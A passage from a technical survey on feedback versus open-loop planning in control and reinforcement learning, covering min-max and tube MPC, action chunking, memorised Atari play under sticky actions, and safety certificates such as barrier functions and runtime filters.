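Mohamed, Chakravorty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control*, obtain the same order when time steps are small, the dynamics are smooth, the control enters them linearly, the control cost is quadratic and the control has no limits. They expand the cost in powers of the noise level. The noise-free term depends only on the planned actions, and the second-order term depends on those actions and the linear part of the feedback. Replanning and the optimal policy agree in both terms.

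Even when the dynamics and costs are twice continuously differentiable, an optimal trajectory that satisfies the usual first-order conditions is not always the unique global optimum, contrary to another claim by Mohamed and colleagues. For example, suppose a point starts at 0 and moves with velocity u for one second, and the cost is u²/2 per second plus (x² − 1)² at the final position x. Going to 0.87 and going to −0.87 are both optimal, with a cost of about 0.44. Staying at 0 also satisfies the first-order conditions but has a cost of 1. Messerer and colleagues exclude such ties by explicitly assuming a unique best action.

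They also make a practical argument for replanning. In the noise-free problem, one can compute the linear part of the feedback without knowing the higher-order parts, but with noise the higher-order parts affect the lower ones. Small numerical errors can therefore spoil a computed stochastic policy. On a one-dimensional system, their computed stochastic policy did no better than replanning, and its performance sometimes varied widely. An exactly computed optimal policy cannot have a higher expected cost than replanning, so these results are evidence about their numerical methods.

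The bound does not cover hard safety limits. Suppose the cart must stay within |x| ≤ 1, starts at 1 and faces gusts of −σ or σ. A planner that leaves out the noise and favors small actions keeps the cart at 1, since that position is safe without gusts. The first gust then pushes the cart past the limit with probability 1/2, however small σ is. The policy u = −x keeps the cart within the limit for any σ up to 1.

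Messerer and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. They simulated a nonlinear system for ten steps, with a steep but smooth penalty for going below −0.1. The loss grew as σ⁴ at first, but when the system started farther from the origin, this relation broke down around σ = 0.1, where the penalty began to matter. They conclude that planners that account for uncertainty are likely to do significantly better only when disturbances are large or constraints are present (as constraints always are in safety problems).

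### Planning for the worst case

*Min-max* predictive control plans for the worst disturbance. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004), in *Feedback min-max model predictive control using a single linear program*, divide most such methods into two kinds. Open-loop methods search for one list of actions that works against all disturbances, while feedback methods search for a list of rules.

Open-loop and feedback planners both measure the state and replan at every step, but the open-loop planner computes each plan as if later actions could not react to later measurements. For the cart with gusts of up to 1 and a horizon of two steps, no fixed list of actions is safe against every gust, so the open-loop planner finds no solution even at the start, although the feedback policy u = −x is safe forever. For this reason, Kerrigan and Maciejowski consider the open-loop form too conservative.

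The feedback form chooses a first action u₀ and then rules μ₁, μ₂, … that give each later action as a function of the state. Such rules have infinitely many unknowns. Scokaert and Mayne's *Min-max feedback model predictive control for constrained linear systems* (1998) reduces the problem to finitely many. If the system is linear, the set of possible disturbances has finitely many corners, and the costs and constraints are convex, it is enough to plan for sequences of corner disturbances. The planner assigns a list of actions to each sequence. A *causality constraint* requires any two lists to agree until the system's states differ, so that the planner can't use future disturbances.

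For two steps of the cart, the corners are w = −1 and w = 1. The planner computes three actions: u₀ = 0, then −1 if the first gust was 1, or 1 if it was −1. If the first gust is 0.4, the cart's position is 0.7 times its position after a gust of 1 plus 0.3 times its position after a gust of −1. Averaging the two planned actions with the same weights gives 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4, which cancels the position exactly. Because the system is linear, the next position is also an average of the positions planned for the corners, so it is safe if the safe region is convex. This argument fails with an obstacle in the middle, because averaging a path that passes on the left with one that passes on the right can produce a collision.

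The number of cases grows exponentially with the horizon. With two possible corner gusts per step, a ten-step plan must cover 1,024 gust sequences and contains up to 1,023 separate actions.

Kerrigan and Maciejowski showed how to solve the feedback problem as a single linear program while guaranteeing stability. Persistent gusts make it impossible to hold a system exactly at the origin, so the controller steers it to a target set that it never leaves under a simple rule u = Kx. For the cart, the interval from −1 to 1 is such a set when K = −1. An earlier cost function that guaranteed stability was discontinuous at the edge of the target set, which standard solvers cannot handle. Kerrigan and Maciejowski replaced it with one that grows continuously with the distance from the set. The resulting policy is a linear function plus a constant on each of several regions, and an engineer can compute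 it before the system runs.

*Tube-based* control avoids the growing tree of cases by allowing only one kind of policy. It plans a list ū for a noise-free copy of the system with state x̄, and applies u = ū + K(x − x̄). For the cart, the deviation e = x − x̄ changes by e′ = (1 + K)e + w. If gusts are at most ½, the deviation can grow without limit when K = 0, which makes the policy a fixed list, but never exceeds ½ when K = −1. With K = −1, the planner has to keep |x̄| and |ū| at ½ or below so that the real position and action stay within 1. It has fewer plans to choose from, but can again work with ordinary lists.

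Recent methods make the policies less restrictive or faster to compute. *Riccati-ZORO* (2025) uses a heuristic to optimise the feedback corrections while the controller is running. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Difference-of-Convex Nonlinear Systems* (2026) extends the averaging of corner actions to a class of nonlinear systems. It writes the measured state as a weighted average of the corners of the current tube section and chooses the weights that need the least control effort. Any such weights keep the next state inside the planned tube for every allowed disturbance. *Data-driven learning of feedback maps for explicit robust predictive control* (2025) trains a function approximator on offline data for uncertain linear systems. The trained function maps the state directly to an action, so the controller no longer has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and a single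 bound on the function's error holds for all states.

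## Learning experiments

A learning experiment measures the payoff J of one trained policy. Its shortfall from the best action sequence has two parts:

v − J = (v − V) + (V − J).

The first part is the limit of the policy class and the second is training error. In large systems, researchers can measure J but usually know neither v nor V, so they can't separate the two parts. On the icy road, for example, a learner that settles on waiting in cell 2 gets a reach-avoid payoff of −2, although v and V are both 1 there. A success is more informative than a failure, because if a state-only policy succeeds from some start in a deterministic system, V and v are both positive there, though no success rate can show that they are equal.

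### Learning two objectives at once

Sharpless and colleagues turned their formulas for reach-always-avoid and reach-reach into a learning algorithm, DOHJ-PPO. It extends proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy network in small steps, using trajectories the current policy has just produced. A second network, the critic, estimates values. DOHJ-PPO adds policies and critics for the simpler tasks. In reach-always-avoid, one critic learns the avoid value A, and the algorithm uses its current estimate to compute the corrected target margin r′ for the main task. All the networks train at the same time.

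The simpler tasks start from states that the main policy has visited, which the paper calls coupled resets. Without coupled resets, the avoid policy might learn to stay safe somewhere far from the goal, and its values would be of little use for the states that matter in the main task.

The tests used four simulated environments: a one-legged hopper, an F-16 fighter jet, a point robot among obstacles (SafetyGym) and a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah). In HalfCheetah's reach-always-avoid task, the runner must jump over an obstacle to reach a target and then avoid crashing into a second obstacle just beyond it. In its reach-reach task, the runner starts between two targets and must run both forwards and backwards, like the cart in the middle of the corridor.

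Of the ten baselines, four treat an objective as a constraint, three are earlier reachability methods, and three come from temporal logic or multi-objective learning. Sharpless and colleagues ran each trained policy on 1,000 trajectories from new random starts. They counted a trajectory as a success if the policy achieved both objectives and as a partial success if it achieved at least one.

DOHJ-PPO had the highest or second-highest success rate in every task and environment, and its lead grew as the tasks became harder. Most baselines often achieved one objective, but few achieved both. One objective can be very easy to achieve. For example, a runner that stands still stays safe forever and earns a partial success without going near the target.

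None of these comparisons isolates the effect of memory. The baselines optimise different objectives, and DOHJ-PPO has additional networks and coupled resets. In a separate test without the coupled resets, DOHJ-PPO did no better than standard baselines. Testing the effect of memory would require training the same algorithm with and without the recorded margins y and z, which by Theorem 3 are all the memory a policy needs.

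Even that test might show little in these environments, because their states include velocities. If the state in the corridor also included the cart's direction of travel, the cart could visit both goals without memory by following the rule "keep going, and turn round at each end".

Sharpless and colleagues also added random noise to the runner's velocities, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2, and compared DOHJ-PPO with the three best baselines for each task. They measured success on 256 trajectories and plotted the best results over three training runs. In reach-always-avoid, DOHJ-PPO's peak success rate was 8 to 22 percentage points above the next best method up to moderate noise, but at the highest noise level all methods did equally badly. In reach-reach, it led by more than 30 points in all but one setting, and by more than 15 in that one. The curves show the best of only three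 runs, so we can't judge from them how reliably the algorithm trains.

Noise also makes the algorithm's equations inexact, because they average over the next state at each step, while the payoff depends on the minimum or maximum over a whole run. Suppose the system starts in a state with safety margin 1 and moves to a state with margin 2. A coin toss then sends it to one of two final states, with margins 2 and −1. Averaging step by step gives the second state a value of ½, so the starting state gets min{ 1, ½ } = ½. But the worst margin is 1 in half of the runs and −1 in the other half, so the average payoff is 0. The computed value is positive even though the system fails half the time. Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees under random dynamics need further work.

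### Between a list and a feedback rule

In *action chunking*, a policy measures the state, outputs a list of actions called a chunk, carries out some or all of it, and measures the state again. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) calls the number of actions in a chunk the chunk length, and the number carried out before replanning the execution horizon. With an execution horizon of 1, the policy uses feedback at every step. If the chunk covers the whole task and the policy never replans, the policy is a fixed action sequence.

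In a deterministic system, the best chunking policy does at least as well as the best state-only policy, because each chunk can contain exactly the actions that the state-only policy would take next. Sometimes it does better. In the corridor with a goal at each end, a chunking policy can use "left, left" in cell 2 and "right, right" in cell 1. Starting from cell 2, the cart moves to cell 1, stays there for a step against the wall, then passes back through cell 2 to cell 3. It visits both goals, which no state-only policy can do from cell 2. The chunking policy has no memory between chunks, but it has a form of memory within each chunk because it keeps track of its place in the list.

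With noise, committing to actions in advance worsens performance, as happened when the cart in gusty wind measured its position only every second step.

### When recorded actions can be replayed

Li, Park and Levine (2025) study Q-learning with action chunks in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*. Ordinary Q-learning trains a critic Q(s, a) to estimate the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each estimate depends on another estimate one step later, so errors can build up over a long task. A chunked critic evaluates h actions together and uses an estimate h steps later, so the chain of estimates is shorter.

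However, a chunked critic can misjudge a list of actions when it learns from recorded data. Suppose the data come from the gusty cart under the safe policy u = −x, with gusts of −1 or 1. Starting from 0, the list "0, −1" appears in the data only when the first gust was 1, and the cart stayed safe in all those runs, so the critic learns that the list is safe. If the cart replays the list, the first gust is −1 half of the time, and the cart leaves the safe region with an overall probability of 1/4.

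*Open-loop consistency* measures how far the result of replaying a recorded chunk can differ from the data. We compare the distribution of later states in the data with the distribution from replaying the chunk from the same starting state. We measure the difference by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. Data are strongly ε-open-loop consistent if this distance is at most ε for every recorded chunk and every step within it. The weak version requires closeness only after averaging over all chunks from the same starting state. In the cart's data, "0, −1" always goes with a first position of 1, but a replay reaches that position only half the time, so ε is at least 1/2.

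Weak consistency doesn't guarantee a good policy. A chunk that succeeded through rare luck hardly changes the average, but the critic may assign it the highest value, and the policy will then choose it every time.

Proposition 3 of the paper covers a policy that learns whole chunks but carries out only the first action of each before replanning. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let γ be the discount factor. Suppose that the data are strongly ε-open-loop consistent, that data from an optimal policy would be too, and that the data contain every chunk the optimal policy would use. If V* is the value of the best feedback policy and V′ is the value of the learned policy, then

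V* − V′ ≤ 3ε / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γʰ)).

For a policy that carries out each chunk to the end, Theorem 3 of the same paper gives a bound smaller by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). This doesn't mean that replanning does worse, because the proof of Proposition 3 shows only that the first action of a good chunk can't be much worse than the best action, and it allows for that loss at every step.

The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and chunks of five actions, no policy can earn more than 100, and the bound falls below 100 only if ε is less than about 0.00016. For chunks carried out to the end, the threshold is about 0.016. The cart data have an ε far above both thresholds, yet replanning works perfectly on the cart because the first action of every recorded chunk is −x, so a policy that uses only first actions is the safe policy u = −x. Li and colleagues give other conditions under which replanning is close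 to optimal even though the same chunks do badly when carried out to the end. Those conditions are based on how much the results of similar recorded behaviour vary.

In a deterministic system, replaying a chunk from the same state always produces the same trajectory, so ε = 0 for any data and both bounds are zero. If the data contain the optimal chunks, the learned policy is optimal whether it replans at every step or only at the end of each chunk. This applies the recording argument to a data set. The result assumes an exact solution of the critic's equation, which a neural network only approximates. It also concerns discounted sums of rewards, for which state-only policies are already optimal, so tasks like reach-reach still need memory.

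### Long chunks for the critic, short ones for the policy

The paper's method, decoupled Q-chunking (DQC), trains the critic on long chunks but has the policy output short ones. A second critic estimates the highest value that a short chunk can reach when extended to a long one. In some experiments, the critic evaluated 25 actions while the policy output five or one.

Li and colleagues tested DQC on six difficult tasks from OGBench, a set of simulated tasks in which a program must learn to reach goals from recorded data alone. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over ten training runs. Q-chunking uses the same chunk length for critic and policy. "Replanning early" means the Q-chunking policy carries out only part of each chunk. The n-step method chooses single actions but trains its critic on several steps of recorded rewards at a time.

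| Task | One-step critic | n-step | Q-chunking | Q-chunking, replanning early | DQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 47 | 93 | 20 | 27 | 98 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 27 | 35 | 40 | 92 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 34 |
| Giant humanoid maze | 0 | 95 | 48 | 80 | 92 |
| 4×5 puzzle | 19 | 93 | 20 | 33 | 96 |
| 4×6 puzzle | 19 | 91 | 28 | 33 | 83 |

The comparison between Q-chunking and its early-replanning version comes closest to testing feedback. Early replanning had a higher average in all six tasks, with the largest gain in the maze, but the confidence intervals overlap in three of the tasks. In a deterministic simulator, carrying out an optimal chunk to the end would do as well as replanning, so any gain from replanning there would reflect flaws in the learned chunks.

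DQC had the highest average in three tasks and tied with an earlier method on the eight-cube task, while the n-step method did best in the maze and the 4×6 puzzle. Both methods look many steps ahead during training but commit to few actions at a time, so long action sequences seem more useful for estimating values than for controlling the system.

### Why longer commitments sometimes help

Experiments show that changing the chunk length also changes what the networks have to learn. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) added chunks to contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a critic learns to distinguish likely future states in a trajectory from unrelated states. Chunks of three actions raised the success rate by an average of 93% in relative terms when the agent collected its own data, and by 32% on manipulation tasks with recorded data.

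In one robot-arm task, Korniak and colleagues varied the chunk length but always replanned after a single action. Success peaked at about 72% with chunks of five and fell almost to zero with chunks of 30 and 50. Replanning after every action rules out commitment to a fixed sequence as the cause. The critic trained on chunks of 30 was the best at predicting which goal a trajectory would reach. When they used the long-chunk critics to train a critic for chunks of five, and then trained a policy on that new critic, success recovered to about 50%. The long-chunk critics had learned useful information, but a policy that had to output 30 or more actions couldn't use it.

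Korniak and colleagues also compared carrying out whole three-action chunks with replanning at every step. With recorded data, the two did about equally well on average over 21 environments. When the agent collected its own data, replanning at every step did worse than the ordinary method without chunks. They leave open how much of the benefit in that setting comes from the critic and how much from committing to whole chunks.

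The best length may also vary within a task. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for long commitments while a robot arm moves through free space and short ones when it is about to grasp or place an object. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses the length according to the expected return, which worked better than choosing it at random in every environment tested.

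The clearest evidence about memory comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained policies that saw only the two most recent observations and predicted 15 actions. They varied how many of those actions the robot carried out before replanning.

When people provided the demonstrations, executing an intermediate number of actions before replanning worked best on all four simulated tasks. When the demonstrations came from a program whose choices depended only on information the policy could also see, replanning after every action worked best. Zeng and colleagues then added hidden behaviors to the program on a furniture-assembly task, such as pausing for a secret number of steps or realigning a table leg several times. With these behaviors, executing more actions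 before replanning again had an advantage.

A robot with two observations can't tell how long it has already paused when copying a pause, so it may pause forever. It may also keep aligning the table leg without ever inserting it. Carrying out a longer chunk can avoid these failures by getting the robot past the point where it would otherwise repeat itself, just as "left, left" makes the cart commit to one end of the corridor before turning back.

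If a lack of memory is the problem, giving the policy more past observations should reduce the need for commitment, and it did. On the furniture task, going from two observations to 20 cut the best execution horizon from six actions to one or two. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden habits, policies with 12 to 20 observations that replanned at least every three actions reached 93.2% success, while the best policy with two observations carried out six actions at a time and reached 90.6%. On two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a small bag, going from two observations to eight cut the best horizon from eight actions to two. These tests used only 20 trials per setting.

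Chunks are usually thought to help because replanning less often gives small errors fewer chances to build up. Zeng and colleagues found some support for this, but the effect was strong only when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations from the program without hidden habits, carrying out four actions at a time worked best, but with 200 or more the advantage mostly disappeared. These experiments isolate memory much better than the DOHJ-PPO tests do, but they don't compare V with v, because the policies were learning to copy an expert rather than to find the best possible behaviour.

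For feedback to help, the policy must also respond well to what it measures. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to an action and tracked whether its effect grew or shrank. Neither replaying the rest of the chunk nor replanning reliably made it shrink. In the gusty wind, the rule u = −x cancels any deviation, but a policy trained only on demonstrations near the centre may not have learned to do so. Goyal suggests explicitly training policies to recover from deviations.

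### Memorised Atari games

Atari games provided an earlier test of fixed action sequences against feedback policies. The Arcade Learning Environment lets programs play games written for the Atari 2600 console. In the environment's original version, almost every game was deterministic and began in the same state every time, so a program could earn a high score by memorising a list of actions and ignoring the screen.

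*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute. The Brute stores the histories it has tried in a tree, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. Because the games are deterministic, trying an action once after a given history is enough to learn its effect. In an earlier evaluation by Bellemare and colleagues, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

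Machado and colleagues then introduced *sticky actions*, where at each step the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of executing the player's new one. A list in which the action changes ten times now runs exactly as written with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The table shows average scores without and with sticky actions for the Brute and for DQN, a neural network that is trained by Q-learning and chooses its actions from the screen.

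| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beat DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, the Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's scores changed by at most 11%. The Brute's low deterministic scores in the other three games are consistent with v ≥ V, because a recording of DQN's actions would have matched DQN's score. The Brute hadn't found a list of actions that good during its 50 million frames of training.

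Varying the start is a weaker remedy. Some researchers had started each game with a random number of steps in which the player did nothing, or from a position taken from a human player's game. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well, because everything after the start remains deterministic and a program can memorise a separate list of actions for each start. In Freeway, doing nothing at the start has no effect.

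Sticky actions became a common standard. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turns them on by default. In its tests, they usually lowered scores but didn't change which of two feedback methods did better. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used them with probability 0.25 in all its experiments, and the version 5 Atari environments in Gymnasium, a widely used library of benchmarks, have the same default. Robot benchmarks often randomise the start instead, as the DOHJ-PPO experiments did. When starts come from a continuous range, a program can't store a list of actions for each one, but a policy can still pass this test without being able to recover from a disturbance during the run.

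## Checking a learned controller

Test runs show how a trained controller behaves from the starts that somebody tried. To say anything about other starts we need a proof, and a proof may establish any of three claims:

- A safe action exists: some action sequence from s stays safe, so v(s) is positive.
- The learned value is correct: the number that a network gives for s equals v(s), or at least has the same sign.
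- The trained policy is safe: running it from s gives a positive payoff.

### A car that brakes too late

A car travels at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 15 m away, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. If it brakes now, it stops 5 m short of the obstacle, so the starting state is safe. A policy that waits to brake until 8 m remain still crashes, at about 4.5 m/s.

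Let the safety margin be the gap to the obstacle, so that v = 5 at this start. Many learning algorithms train the value and the policy as separate networks, so the value network may correctly output 5 while the policy crashes, or wrongly output −1 while the policy brakes in time. Recording a safe policy's actions proves that safe actions exist, but their existence doesn't prove that the policy takes them.

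In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) distinguish the safe set of one policy from the largest safe set, the viability kernel. At 10 m/s, the largest safe set contains all gaps above 10 m, while the safe set of the waiting policy is empty. Their algorithm learns the safety value of the policy it is training and uses that value to limit the reward the policy can gain from risky behaviour. They report almost no safety violations in tests, which is evidence about the trained policies but not a certificate of their safety.

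### What a search for a safe sequence proves

In a deterministic system, if a policy crashes from a start where some fixed action sequence stays safe, the policy is at fault. For the car, "brake until stopped" is such a sequence. Failing to find a safe sequence doesn't prove that the start is unsafe unless the search covers every sequence. For example, if we search only decelerations up to 3 m/s², the car needs at least 16.7 m to stop, so every candidate crashes even though the start is safe.

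A short argument can sometimes rule out all sequences at once. With 8 m left at 10 m/s, the car must crash, because full braking takes 10 m and no other action slows the car faster. Without such an argument, we would have to try every sequence, and three actions over 50 steps give 3⁵⁰ sequences, or about 7 × 10²³.

Hsu and colleagues trained policies for two simulated cars in a game where an attacker tries to reach a target before a defender catches it. To test the policies, they fixed the attacker's policy and ran a restricted search over the defender's actions, trying 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences that each held an action for five steps at a time. If the most damaging run was still unfinished after 50 steps, they searched again from where it ended.

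In 33% of the sampled starts where the attacker had beaten the learned defender, the search found a sequence that kept the attacker from winning, so the attacker's success from those starts was not guaranteed. In 1.2% of the sampled starts where the learned defender had won, the search found no winning sequence. The defender had produced one in each case, but it changed actions more often than the search allowed.

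### Filters that keep a safe way out

We can also use safe sequences to protect a system while it runs. A *runtime filter* checks each action that a controller proposes and replaces it if necessary. It stores a sequence that is safe from the current state and ends in a permanently safe state, meaning one where a known action keeps the system safe forever. For the car, any standstill short of the obstacle is permanently safe. At each step, the filter does the following:

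1. It predicts the next state under the proposed action.
2. It looks for a safe sequence from there to a permanently safe state.
3. If it finds one, it carries out the proposed action and stores the new sequence.
4. If it finds none, it carries out the first action of the stored sequence and keeps the rest.

Either way, the filter has a safe sequence from the new state, so by induction the system never fails. The search in step 2 needn't be exhaustive. If it misses a safe sequence, the filter rejects a safe action, which reduces performance but not safety.

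Suppose the filter acts every 0.1 seconds, the controller always proposes coasting, and step 2 tries only full braking. The car covers 1 m per step. At gaps of 15, 14, 13 and 12 m, the filter accepts coasting because the next gap is more than the 10 m needed to stop. At 11 m, coasting would leave exactly 10 m, and even full braking would then bring the car to rest touching the obstacle. The filter therefore brakes at 11 m, and the car stops 1 m short of the obstacle.

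The filter works only if its predictions are right. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop, so the filter brakes too late and the car hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s. A filter that assumed 4 m/s² would brake 13 m from the obstacle and prevent a crash on either surface. If disturbances can change along the way, the stored plan must be safe under all of them, which is easier to achieve with a feedback rule than with a fixed list of actions.

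### Simulating the learned policy

Hsu and colleagues built a filter of this kind from a learned reach-avoid policy. Before each step, a simulator applies the proposed action and then runs the learned policy from the resulting state. If the simulated run reaches the goal safely, the filter accepts the action. Otherwise, the learned policy takes over. The run can end at the goal instead of in a permanently safe state, because the reach-avoid task requires safety only until the system reaches the goal. The filter doesn't need to store the action sequence, since a state-only policy will choose the same actions again from the same states.

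They call the policy an "untrusted oracle" because the filter uses its actions only after checking them in simulation. Reading the sign of the learned value would be faster, but the sign was often wrong. In the table, a false success means that the value predicted success but the policy failed, and a false failure means the opposite.

| System | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
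| Car with a high turning rate | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with a low turning rate | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
| Attacker and defender | 23.3% | 6.7% |

If the simulator is accurate, simulating the policy lowers the false-success rate to zero for the two single cars, because the prediction is then the outcome itself. The remaining errors, at 4.8% and 2.5%, are false failures, where the task is possible from the start state but the learned policy can't do it. In the game, a simulated run is weaker evidence because it shows the result against only one defender. The search over defender sequences showed how often a different defender could change that result.

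### A one-step certificate for staying safe

To certify many starts at once, we can look for a function h of the state with two properties:

- h(s) ≤ 0 in every unsafe state.
- From every state with h(s) > 0, some action leads to a next state with h > 0.

A policy that always takes such an action then keeps h positive, by induction, so from any state with h > 0 it never enters an unsafe state. We only have to check one step from each state to establish safety over an infinite run. This one-step check is the yes-or-no form of the inequality that made every solution of the avoid Bellman equation cautious.

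For the car, let

h = gap − speed²/10,

with the gap in metres and the speed in metres per second. This is the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. If the gap is zero or less, so is h. Under full braking, speed²/10 falls by exactly the distance covered, so h stays constant. The formula therefore certifies every combination of gap and speed with h > 0. It gives 5 at the start and −2 where the waiting policy begins to brake.

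These two properties prove only that a safe action exists. To certify a particular policy π, the second property must hold for the action π(s). The waiting policy violates it at a gap of 11 m, where coasting for 0.1 seconds lowers h from 1 to 0. No other function that is positive at the start can certify this policy, because a certificate would prove the policy safe, and it crashes.

If there are disturbances, h must stay positive after each of them. The check also depends on the model that predicts the next state. On the wet road, h falls by 0.2 for every metre the car travels under full braking, so a car with a small positive h can still crash.

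### Learned values as barrier functions

Control engineers call a function like h a *control barrier function*. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) use a slightly stronger condition in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*. They require that some action keep h at or above (1 − α)h(s), for a fixed 0 < α ≤ 1, so that h loses at most a fraction α of its value in that step. They also count h = 0 as safe.

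They show that an ordinary reinforcement learning value can satisfy this condition. The learner receives a reward of 1 for each safe step, and the run ends at the first failure. With discount factor γ, a state from which the system can stay safe forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). A state from which it can take at most k more safe steps is worth (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). Suppose γ = 0.99 and the system always fails within 10 steps when failure is unavoidable. States from which the system can stay safe forever are then worth 100, and the others are worth at most 9.6. Subtracting any threshold between these two numbers from the value gives a barrier function.

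Because of the gap, a threshold of 50 works even if the learned value is wrong by up to 40 in every state. If a state's learned value is at least 50, its true value is at least 10, so the state is safe. Some action then leads to another safe state, where the true value is 100 and the learned value is at least 60. This argument requires the assumption that unavoidable failures happen quickly. If the system can delay an unavoidable failure for 69 steps, the true value is above 50, so this threshold would mark the state as safe.

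Tan and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. They trained several kinds of network and measured the *validity* and *coverage* of each. Validity is the fraction of sampled states where both barrier conditions hold, and coverage is the fraction that the network marks as safe. Higher validity tended to come with lower coverage.

A plain network produced a policy that averaged 493 out of a possible 500, but its value function was a poor certificate, valid at only 48% of the sampled states. Episodes lasted about 9 steps on average when this value function was used to filter random actions. Restricting the network's output to the possible range of values raised validity to 75%. Adding training on states that the designer knows to be unsafe raised it to nearly 100%.

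Even the best filter did not keep all its 100 test episodes safe. Tan and colleagues explain that validity is a statistical measure, not a proof. A few bad states can matter a lot if they lie near the edge of the certified set, because the filter has to intervene there. The filter needs no model while it runs, since the network scores each action directly. But the training data and the validity checks came from a simulator, so the results may not carry over to a cart that moves differently.

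### A certificate for reaching a goal must measure progress

Keeping a function positive is not enough to guarantee reaching a goal. In the earlier waiting example, if h = 1 in both states, the policy that always stays in state 0 keeps h positive but never reaches the goal, state 1.

A certificate that a controller reaches its goal must therefore include a quantity that can't improve forever. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) uses a function C that is negative in unsafe states. Along a run, C must stay at zero or above and fall by at least a fixed amount ε at each step until the goal. If C starts at C₀, the run must reach the goal within C₀/ε steps, rounded up, because C would otherwise become negative.

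In the waiting example, the function with C(0) = 1 and C(1) = 0 certifies the policy that goes from state 0 to the goal. No function certifies the policy that stays in state 0, because C(0) would have to be smaller than itself. The fixed amount ε is also necessary, because a robot that halves its distance to a point at each step keeps getting closer but never reaches it.

Subramanian and colleagues require these conditions only along given demonstration runs, for a family of related tasks. They prove that those runs succeed, but the proof doesn't cover neighbouring starts. They then train a network to approximate C and count how often other policies violate the conditions on new tasks. Policies with fewer violations solved more of the tasks. The count can be computed from recorded runs without a model of the dynamics, but it can only rank policies, not certify them.

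A discounted value can also measure progress. With the discount that keeps the reach-avoid set exact and a greedy policy, a positive value grows by a factor of at least 1/γ per step until arrival. The value cannot exceed the largest target margin, r*, so from a state with value w > 0 the system arrives within log(w/r*)/log γ steps. If γ = 0.96, w = 0.1 and r* = 0.5, this is at most 39 steps. Tabbara and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for a policy computed from a lower bound on the value.

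### A filter for a task with goals

A runtime filter can also allow endless waiting. The filter of So and colleagues accepts any action after which the task is still possible. They prove that the task then always remains possible, but not that the system completes it. In the waiting example, the filter lets a controller stay in state 0 forever, because the goal is always one step away. With a deadline of five steps, it accepts four waits and then forces the move to the goal. So and colleagues prove that the filtered system completes the task if every goal has a deadline.

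The filter was demonstrated on a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. The drone had to reach a worksite within 50 steps, get a key before going through any doors, avoid obstacles, and keep visiting a wood store and a saw. Its own controller only steered it toward the worksite. Without a filter, or with a filter for safety alone, the drone crashed or got trapped. With the filter for the full task, it met all the requirements.

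This demonstration shows that the method can run on hardware, but So and colleagues don't report the number of trials or the success rate. The repeated visits have no deadline, so the paper's completion theorem doesn't cover this task. The model is a grid of cells, and the filter sends the drone to the centre of one cell after another. The guarantee therefore applies to the real drone only if a separate low-level controller follows these moves accurately and avoids obstacles between the centres.

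### Certifying a sequence against disturbances

Li and colleagues, whose discount keeps the reach-avoid set exact, propose an action sequence with a learned policy and then certify the sequence. They simulate the policy for T steps without disturbances and record its actions, then bound how far disturbances can push the state from this simulated run when the system repeats those actions.

Suppose the start is uncertain by up to ε and each disturbance has size at most δ. Let L and M be the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, so that a difference in the state grows by a factor of at most L per step and a disturbance of size δ adds at most Mδ. After t steps, the drift is at most

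Lᵗε + (1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)Mδ.

They subtract from each margin the largest change this drift could cause. If the reduced target margin is positive at some time and the reduced safety margins are positive until then, the sequence succeeds from every start within ε, whatever the disturbances are. With ε = 0.1 and Mδ = 0.01, the bound after 15 steps is 0.25 for L = 1 but 0.74 for L = 1.1. The bound grows because a fixed sequence can't correct deviations, so the method may fail to certify a start from which a feedback policy would succeed.

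Their second method is slower but can be less conservative. It encloses all states that the disturbances could produce in a convex set and computes the lowest margin in that set. Each computation is a second-order cone program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard solvers handle well. In both examples, the two methods could run about ten times a second and certify all starting states within 0.1 of the current state, so they can tolerate some error in measuring that state.

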